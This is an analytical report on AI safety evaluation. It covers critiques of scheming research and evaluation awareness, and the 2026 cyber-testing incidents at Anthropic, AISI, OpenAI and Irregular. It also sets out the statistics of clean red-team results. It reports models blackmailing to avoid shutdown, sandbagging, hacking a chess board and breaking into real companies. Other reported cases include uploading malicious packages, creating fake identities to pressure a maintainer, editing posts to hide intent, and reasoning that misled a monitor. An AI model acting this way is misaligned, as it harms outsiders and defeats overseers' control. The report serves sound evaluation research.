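*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025), by twelve researchers at UK AISI, criticises the wider study of "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and such stories convinced many people that apes could form sentences. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between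 his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. One famous "sentence" of 16 signs only repeated a request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the evidence for scheming by AI systems is anecdotal, lacks controls, rests on unclear theory and is described in exaggerated language. They don't deny that these systems might scheme.

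Their main example of an anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and posed as a blind person to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. Defenders of such evidence say that one case is enough to prove a behaviour possible, but even that proof needs a full record. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

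Researchers need a control condition, a comparison that differs only in the factor under study, to rule out ordinary causes of a harmful result. In a study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and they did. This may only show that models follow instructions. In a chess study, o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, some of which may have been bad moves.

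Researchers who run these tests largely accept that they need controls when they make claims about what a model tends to do. They see less need for controls when they are looking for failures in its training, because one counterexample refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. The distinction is sound, but researchers who skip the control should report the counterexample without a percentage. The percentage isn't needed to refute the claim, and readers could mistake it for evidence of a tendency.

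Controls can help show which part of a scenario causes a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time when the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals out of future models. The error rate fell to 27.8 per cent without that statement, and to 16.7 per cent when the statement applied to the other label instead. The transcripts and correct answers were the same each time, so the stated consequence probably caused most of the errors. The researchers had chosen topics that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the experiment isn't a fair comparison with other companies'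 models.

Summerfield and colleagues say that studies rarely explain how to tell scheming from following instructions. A researcher who tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then tells it to shut down has given it conflicting instructions. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered. The comparison is useful, but wavering over desserts doesn't involve disabling anything. A fairer test would put the same conflict and the same obstacle into an alarming story and a harmless one, and compare how often the model disables the obstacle in each.

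They make a related complaint about the blackmail study, saying its supplementary materials "admit" that the scenario left the model no other way to reach its goal. A researcher involved in the study objects to the word "admit", because Anthropic had said prominently that it was stress-testing the models. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't make the scenario more informative about ordinary use.

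Critics object to describing models with words such as "pretending", which appears 137 times in one paper. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict how the actor will behave off stage. Defenders of this language accept the comparison but argue that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe what a character believes and wants. They say that the helpful assistant is the character customers usually meet, and that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs. This reply is persuasive when a test leaves the assistant as it is, but less so when the scenario gives it a new primary goal, because the tester has then changed the character.

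Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome shouldn't affect how researchers assess the evidence for it, though some people would accept weaker evidence because the stakes are so high. A government can still take precautions on weak evidence, as long as nobody describes it as strong. Summerfield and colleagues are more sympathetic to concerns about speed. Models improve every few months, and a researcher who ran every possible control might publish a warning too late to be of much use.

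### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make even a well-controlled scenario misleading. The usual fear is that it makes a model look better than it is. According to Lynch's post in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Claude in the 2025 study resorted to blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, but only 6.5 per cent of the time when it concluded that it was a test. This gap doesn't prove that suspecting a test made Claude hold back, because another difference between the runs may have affected both its conclusion and its behaviour. Asking Claude whether the situation was real may also have changed what it did. Both figures are far below the 96 per cent that *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* gives for Claude Opus 4, although the versions of the scenario may have differed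 in other ways.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often included speculation that the shutdown message was a trick, or that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite it. Google DeepMind used a model to classify this reasoning in the runs where Gemini hadn't complied at once. It found speculation that the message might be part of the challenge in 33 per cent of these runs under the original instructions, and in 89 per cent under instructions that mentioned shutdown.

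The second percentage is higher because non-compliance without speculation that the shutdown might be part of the game fell from about 62 per cent of all runs to under 2 per cent. Most of the non-compliant runs that remained after the warning included that speculation. Readers who took those runs as evidence of how Gemini would respond to a real shutdown could easily overestimate the danger.

More recent measurements don't show which effect is stronger. Lynch and colleagues tested whether agents would interfere with an AI experiment they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, far more than any other model, and it also wrote most often that it might be in a test. But it interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, these rates are too close to show whether suspicion made any difference.

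Counting what a model writes also misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic's researchers addressed this by suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. This is better evidence that recognition affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the model instead of sorting its runs afterwards, although the change may have had other effects. The earlier score of zero was probably too reassuring. But 7 per cent is far below the 2025 rates, so recognition probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

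In 2025, researchers measured evaluation awareness by showing models a transcript and asking whether it came from an evaluation. The models were right more often than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that recognizing a test in a transcript is different from knowing that one is being tested. A model may have the skill without using it during its own test.

Evaluators make scenarios more realistic by adding tools, message histories and plausible documents, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But a scenario can convince a model completely and still describe a situation that almost never occurs. The details that put pressure on a model, such as an affair, an unreachable chief executive and a five o'clock deadline, may also reveal the test because together they look contrived. The surest way to remove the remaining clues is to connect the model to real systems,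 and in the incidents of summer 2026 agents caused trouble in such systems without any fictional company being involved.

### Five checks for a contrived test

1. Is there a control condition? For the blackmail scenario, one control would be the same emails without the planned shutdown. If the model threatened the supervisor in those runs too, the shutdown couldn't be the reason.

2. How many scenarios did the testers discard? "Hundreds of prompts" and "about the second attempt" imply very different things about how easily a behaviour appears, even if the final rates are equal. The testers should also name the models on which they developed the scenario. Lynch and colleagues do this, and warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version that would have made it fail.

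3. Do small changes matter? If a rate moves from 7 to 84 per cent because of a sentence or two, neither figure describes the model in general. A change to the supporting characters can have a similar effect. In a scenario about leaking confidential information, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked nothing itself in 20 runs, but it had done so more often in earlier versions with a more active human go-between.

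4. Did the testers try a benign explanation? Google DeepMind did so when it removed the conflict between shutdown and the task. A behaviour that disappears after rewording isn't necessarily innocent, though, because the new wording may have removed a motive along with the confusion. Researchers argued over this when o3 deliberately failed arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. Clearer documents stopped the behaviour, which suggested that o3 had misunderstood what the user wanted. Further data showed that o3 also underperformed when the user's request didn't mention deployment, but not when a high score had an unrelated consequence, such as losing points. Confusion alone doesn't easily explain that pattern.

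5. Does the claim stop at possibility, or extend to frequency? A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent in that scenario, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and its rate elsewhere could be quite different. If the wholesaler reads that a model has blackmailed a fictional executive, it has a good reason to keep its invoice agent away from employees' private emails. It can't use the study's 96 per cent to estimate the chance that the agent will blackmail one of its clerks.

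## What happened when hard tests reached real people and systems?

The supervisor Claude blackmailed in 2025 was fictional, so nobody was harmed. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people. The evaluators hadn't planned this, and some learned of it only months later.

### A fictional company with a real name

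For Irregular's test about the malicious employee and the confidential database, the engineers made up a name for the employer without noticing that it matched a real organisation's web address. Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

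On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its own records for anything similar. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, in six of the 141,006 runs it searched, and it learned of them only through this search. It described them publicly on 30 July. Each involved a different model, running without the filters that protect the public versions.

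In four of the six runs, the fictional company's name matched a real company's. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and broke in with basic techniques. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

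In another run, Claude Mythos 5 decided to get into its fictional target by uploading a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry most Python users install software from. It first wrote that this would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It needed an email address to open an account, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The company's scanner leaked login details, which the model used to get further into the company's systems.

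In the remaining run, when an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped.

Of the three models, only the newest stopped. Anthropic saw some reason for hope in this but warned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

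### Anthropic revises its account

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July search, which relied on an AI agent to find suspicious runs, had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

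Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, which the September report calls biased reasoning and recklessness. That report also says Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

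Several experiments with Mythos 5 led to this change. In one, researchers took each piece of information the model had received during the run and showed it alone to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

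Another experiment tested whether the model's stated belief controlled its actions. The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but it still went beyond its test environment in about 45 per cent. This suggests that a false belief was not the main cause, since weakening the belief did not change the behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

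The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers shortly after settling on its plan, but hardly ever by the time it published the package. This decline suggests that the model adapted its reasoning to a course it had already chosen.

Anthropic acknowledges that these methods have weaknesses. The replays start in the middle of a run, so some of the misbehaviour may continue what came before. Anthropic also used other AI models to classify most of the answers, and the wording of a question affected the reply. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

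The new analysis also made the research model's decision to stop much less reassuring. When the researchers replayed its run from earlier points, the model continued the attack more often than not, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better than it had in July, because it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But it had done more damage than Anthropic first reported. It had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

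### What OpenAI, Meta and Irregular said

Anthropic was not the only customer affected. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had notified it of a similar incident six days earlier. An OpenAI model had exploited a real website with the same name as its fictional target, then found login details and used them on the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data. Meta published less. It said that its models had breached another organisation in much the same way and promised a full retrospective, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

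Irregular published its own account later in August. It attributes the matching name to a human oversight and says the real address was not widely known. It also says that the model's instructions included the fictional target's internal addresses, and that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular argues that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three July incidents had a different fictional scenario. Neither the malicious package nor the scan of 9,000 addresses resulted from a matching name.

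The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects objections from security experts. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one, and that Irregular doesn't say how many there were. He also finds three different explanations in the post for the matching name: an oversight, the obscurity of the real address, and the fact that new addresses appear all the time. The first two are compatible, because a careless check is more likely to miss an obscure address, but the third applies only if the real address didn't exist yet when Irregular chose the name. Irregular could settle this by publishing the dates when it chose the name and when the address appeared. Woodward's broader complaint is that an outside reader can't check anything in the post.

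Some of the other criticism is weaker. The Record sees a possible contradiction between Irregular's statement that manual review is insufficient and its promise to do more of it, but manual review can be necessary without being enough. The article also says Irregular didn't state whether it had notified the affected outsiders, but Irregular's post says it made sure they were notified, though it gives no details. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec makes the more damaging point that telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones is essentially the job customers hire such an evaluator to do.

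### Three days at AISI

In late July, UK AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Within minutes, staff began reading the agent's record and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs since 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their runs.

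The most serious actions were part of one sustained effort in which an agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent files to real people, and one recipient who suspected an attack opened the code in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

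GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less dramatic. According to OpenAI, the model used a login token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, with attack code on it. That setup didn't work, and nobody outside appears to have contacted the server.

The instructions were better than those in Irregular's environment. They named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but they didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed to be told this. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope.

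### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident at OpenAI earlier in July prompted Anthropic's search. Agents in a hacking test used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described this at the time as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigation in August found instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

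### Comparing the cases

The table compares the three incidents Anthropic reported in July with AISI's. "Solvable" means the agent could have completed the task without leaving the scope.

| | Matching name (Opus 4.7) | Software package (Mythos 5) | Unrelated company (research model) | AISI's ranges (Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt said | A simulation with no internet | A simulation with no internet | A simulation with no internet | A capture-the-flag exercise on simulated networks |
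| Network access | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scope wording | No limits on where to look | No limits on where to look | No limits on where to look | Permitted and forbidden systems named, but no rules for internet use |
| Solvable? | Probably, since most runs stayed inside, but these four had trouble reaching the target | Unclear, as Anthropic doesn't know the intended solution | Unclear, as the model couldn't reach the target | Yes, but some prompts implied otherwise |
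| Who noticed | Anthropic, in a later search | Anthropic, in a later search | Anthropic, in a later search | AISI's security team |
| How long it took | Less than four months | Less than four months | Less than four months | Three days or less |
| Harm | Stolen login details, user data downloaded, records deleted | Malicious code on 15 systems, one security company's database entered | One company's application broken into | None found, though real people faced attempted deception |

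Agents tried to deceive people in the test with the best-written scope in the table, so instructions about computers evidently don't cover everything an agent can do to a person. The table also shows the value of watching the network. AISI noticed its incident within days through a general alarm, although it had no monitoring designed for the test. Anthropic had complete records of its runs, but nobody had searched them for this kind of event.

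The two headline figures, 6 in 141,006 runs for Anthropic and 10 in 122 for AISI, don't give comparable rates because they cover different kinds of runs. Anthropic searched every cyber evaluation run in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, across many kinds of test. AISI's 122 runs all posed one hard challenge with the internet open. The figures work out to about one run in 23,500 and one in 12, but they don't show that AISI's test was almost 2,000 times as dangerous. To get a comparable rate for the matching name, one would need the number of times Opus 4.7 attempted that scenario. If it made 200 attempts, for instance, its four break-ins would amount to 2 per cent.

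The definitions differ too. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to somebody's systems. AISI counted any action outside the scope, including failed attempts and opening accounts. AISI would probably have counted fewer cases under Anthropic's definition, and Anthropic would probably have counted more under AISI's. AISI also had few enough runs to combine automated searches with close reading by experts, while Anthropic's first search missed a case. That case came from transcripts outside the original set, so adding it to make seven in 141,006 would be wrong.

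In AISI's test, Mythos 5 left the scope in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to leave the scope, a gap at least this large in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single run may therefore have led several others to leave the scope, so the evidence for a difference between the models is weaker than the calculation implies.

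### Did an open connection cause the incidents?

There is little to suggest that the companies staged the incidents to advertise their models' power, though Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators wondered whether they had. A government institute found similar behaviour in its own test, and developers gain little from admitting that their models took strangers' data, since the admission could expose them to legal claims.

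Operator error is a much better explanation. If the networks had been closed, the agents in Irregular's and AISI's tests could not have reached outsiders unless they broke out, as OpenAI's agents did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and calls Anthropic's four cases a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. The four cases shared a fault, which supports this view, but a faulty connection only gives an agent the opportunity to reach outsiders, and most agents that had the opportunity didn't use it.

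People disagree about how hard the error would have been to avoid. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, replied in effect that an evaluator could follow every existing practice and still need new ones. Mittelsteadt's view fits Irregular's case, where checking the connection before the test would have been enough. Fredrikson's view better fits the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

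AISI made an error of judgement. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and, as it admits, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the Hugging Face attack required only abilities that several benchmarks had already measured. Its examples include AISI's own cyber ranges and a test from Irregular, so the evaluators had helped produce the evidence that their precautions were out of date.

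### Would clearer instructions have prevented them?

Anthropic suggested in July that its models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Its later experiments support this only in part. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when there were three steps in between.

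This result is a problem for anyone who relies on a scope document. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a model may read an instruction many hours before the decision it is meant to control. The replays don't show exactly how fast the effect fades, because they began after the model had gone wrong. A rule that a model reads before it has made any plans might stay effective for longer.

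AISI's later work gives even less reason to trust instructions. AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work, like the one a model receives when the full record of a long run no longer fits in its memory. They had edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

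In Anthropic's replays, by contrast, an unambiguous statement did stop the upload. The two groups studied different incidents, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The position of the warning may also explain the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model had received, while AISI's was part of a longer summary. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### What does an impossible task do to an agent?

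AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative solutions and more rule-breaking. One reason to expect this is that an agent keeps trying methods until one works, and only forbidden methods remain once the permitted ones fail. Several of the summer's cases fit the pattern. Opus 4.7 and the research model went online after they failed to reach their intended targets, and the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abandon its task.

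Difficulty isn't the whole explanation, though. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went beyond the scope even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts can't have caused those actions. Faulty prompts may still have made out-of-scope actions more common, but measuring this would take many runs of one model with the correct prompt and many with the faulty one. Mythos 5's nine runs are too few for this comparison, especially as some of the agents were using what others had left behind.

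An impossible task also makes a capability test unreliable. Suppose the wholesaler's evaluator forgets to load one supplier's record and tells the invoice agent to clear every invoice. The agent can leave that supplier's invoices uncleared or look for the missing details somewhere it isn't allowed to go. An agent that follows the rules gets a lower score however skilled it is, so if the wholesaler chose the agent that cleared the most invoices, it might well pick the one most willing to break the rules.

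The same task can be a useful test of behaviour if the evaluator builds it on purpose and seals it off. Anthropic now does this with a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to predict what they would do to a real target.

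### How much was due to the models?

AISI's test gave seven models similar conditions, and Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs with out-of-scope actions. On 23 October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) added a more controlled comparison. Researchers restarted the run from one point in the transcript with four different models. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83 per cent of replays, and the other three did so in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. All four had the same instructions, obstacle and history, so differences between the models must explain most of the gap. Mythos 5 may have been slightly more likely to continue because the history was its own.

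On the same day, AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the original test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. It also often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5 never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. Random confusion would have produced some errors of both kinds.

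These findings weaken the common defence that the models only did what the tests required. The New York Times reports that Irregular's Lahav took roughly this position in August. Every agent was trying to complete its exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task in its incidents, but other models received the same task and did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly concludes in its reasoning that real people are simulated could do the same outside a test.

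Such reasoning can also mislead the software meant to catch it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's arguments led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. But the filters on the public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the July incidents, which is some reassurance for ordinary customers.

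Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar, less pronounced results in models from other developers. In September, UK AISI tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, so no outsider was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Newer models are therefore not always better behaved, although Anthropic's have improved on Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether that improvement comes from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they are being evaluated.

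The agents could reach outsiders because of the open connections. Differences between models explain much of why some did and others didn't. Vague scope and extreme difficulty probably made the behaviour more likely, but the evidence for their separate effects is weaker.

### What METR has reviewed so far

Most of the evidence about these tests comes from the organisations that ran them or built the models. Anthropic has already had to correct one of its own accounts. In September it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, to last at least eight weeks. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR on a review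 of its own incident.

Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for the results. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a section of a report Anthropic wrote in August, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from that report alone. Older terms let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. On 5 November, METR published a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

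According to The Decoder, METR says a proper investigation should cover the conditions of the incident, the safeguards that were active, any attempts to deceive people, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should also trace the behaviour to the model's training, which would require outside experts to run the models and analyse the training data. When Anthropic looked for such a cause itself, it found examples of biased reasoning in records of Mythos 5's training, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, and it couldn't identify a single cause.

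## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

Anthropic's July search missed an incident that the company found only in September, so finding nothing more in July was weak evidence that nothing more existed. Adversarial tests have the same weakness. A successful attack that others can repeat shows that the system can fail in that way, but if no attack succeeds, we know only that these testers, with their skills, tools and time, didn't find a way in. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that various faults in AI models had gone undetected during red teaming.

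A clean result still has some value, and in simple cases anyone can calculate how much.

### What 300 clean trials rule out

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

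The bound's 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find nothing. The chance that this particular system's rate is below 1 per cent also depends on what people knew about the system before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

Small tests nearly always miss rare faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would show up in 300 runs only about 3 per cent of the time, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Such a fault can still matter in a busy product, since a company that processes 50,000 invoices a year would encounter it about five times. The summer's incidents occurred less than once in 10,000 runs in Irregular's advanced simulations, so a customer who ran 300 simulations and saw nothing would have learned almost nothing about that danger.

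If none of the wholesaler's 200 forged invoices got through, the bound would be 1.5 per cent.

### Why even this bound is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test prompts often come from a small number of templates, so a system that handles one prompt will probably handle its near-copies too. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Suppose the wholesaler's evaluator made 20 forgeries from each of ten designs. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 200 invoices would count as about 69 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1.5 to about 4.3 per cent.

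The trials must also resemble what the system will encounter in use. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found the attack prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This doesn't show that the prompts imitate real attacks poorly, because most real requests aren't attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Most testing is also still limited to English, according to Majumdar and colleagues.

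Attackers choose their inputs and learn from failure. A fraudster whose first forgery fails can change the layout and try again, and once a forgery gets through, the fraudster can send more like it. The agent's failure rate against this fraudster could jump from zero to nearly 100 per cent in a day without any change to the agent. The average failure rate over 200 prepared forgeries can't predict that jump. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers could get past defences that had held up in fixed tests.

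Good testers search for failures too, instead of sampling situations at random. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that Anthropic has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests. The 3/*n* bound suits those later tests better than the search.

A clean result can also go out of date. A developer may update the model, or a customer may connect it to a new database or payment tool. Even if the system doesn't change, somebody may run it with more computing power than the test allowed.

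Sometimes a test finds nothing because the test is broken. *Auditing the Audit* describes faults in the software that researchers use to check benchmarks, such as changes to prompts that silently had no effect. It examined five safety benchmarks on two models, and none of the ten combinations met its standard for confirmatory evidence. An evaluator can guard against a broken test with a positive control, running the same test on a system known to have the fault being tested for. If the test finds nothing there either, its clean result for the customer's system is very little evidence that the system lacks the fault.

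### How far should a clean result change your mind?

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides by comparing the hypothesis that the system fails at a worrying rate *p* with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. A clean result in *n* trials multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and a worrying rate of 0.1 per cent, the formula gives 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should still give the worrying one about a 44 per cent chance after a clean result. If the worrying rate were 1 per cent, the same result would reduce that chance to about 7 per cent. The table gives Kaur's figures for four rates.

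| Worrying failure rate | Chance that a system with this rate passes 520 trials | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | Clean trials needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The last column would apply to a regulator that initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe and considered releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

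Kaur proves two theorems from this formula. Once the customer sets a maximum number of trials and the amount of evidence it requires, there is a boundary failure rate. A clean test within that maximum can provide the required evidence for faults more common than the boundary, but not for rarer ones. With at most 100,000 trials and a requirement to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 failures in 100,000. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any single result can change the odds within a given maximum number of trials.

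Both theorems assume approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter scoring rule can help because it counts more events as failures, which makes failures less rare. For example, the wholesaler could count as a failure every forgery that the agent didn't flag as suspicious, even if the agent never queued it for payment.

The mathematics is sound and, as Kaur says, elementary, but the results depend heavily on the choice of hypotheses. When the worrying rate is 1 per cent, 520 clean trials favour the lower rate of 0.5 per cent by nearly 14 to 1. But a system with a rate of 0.5 per cent would pass that test only about 7 per cent of the time, so an even lower rate fits the result better than either. A customer who couldn't tolerate 0.5 per cent should use its own limit as the worrying rate.

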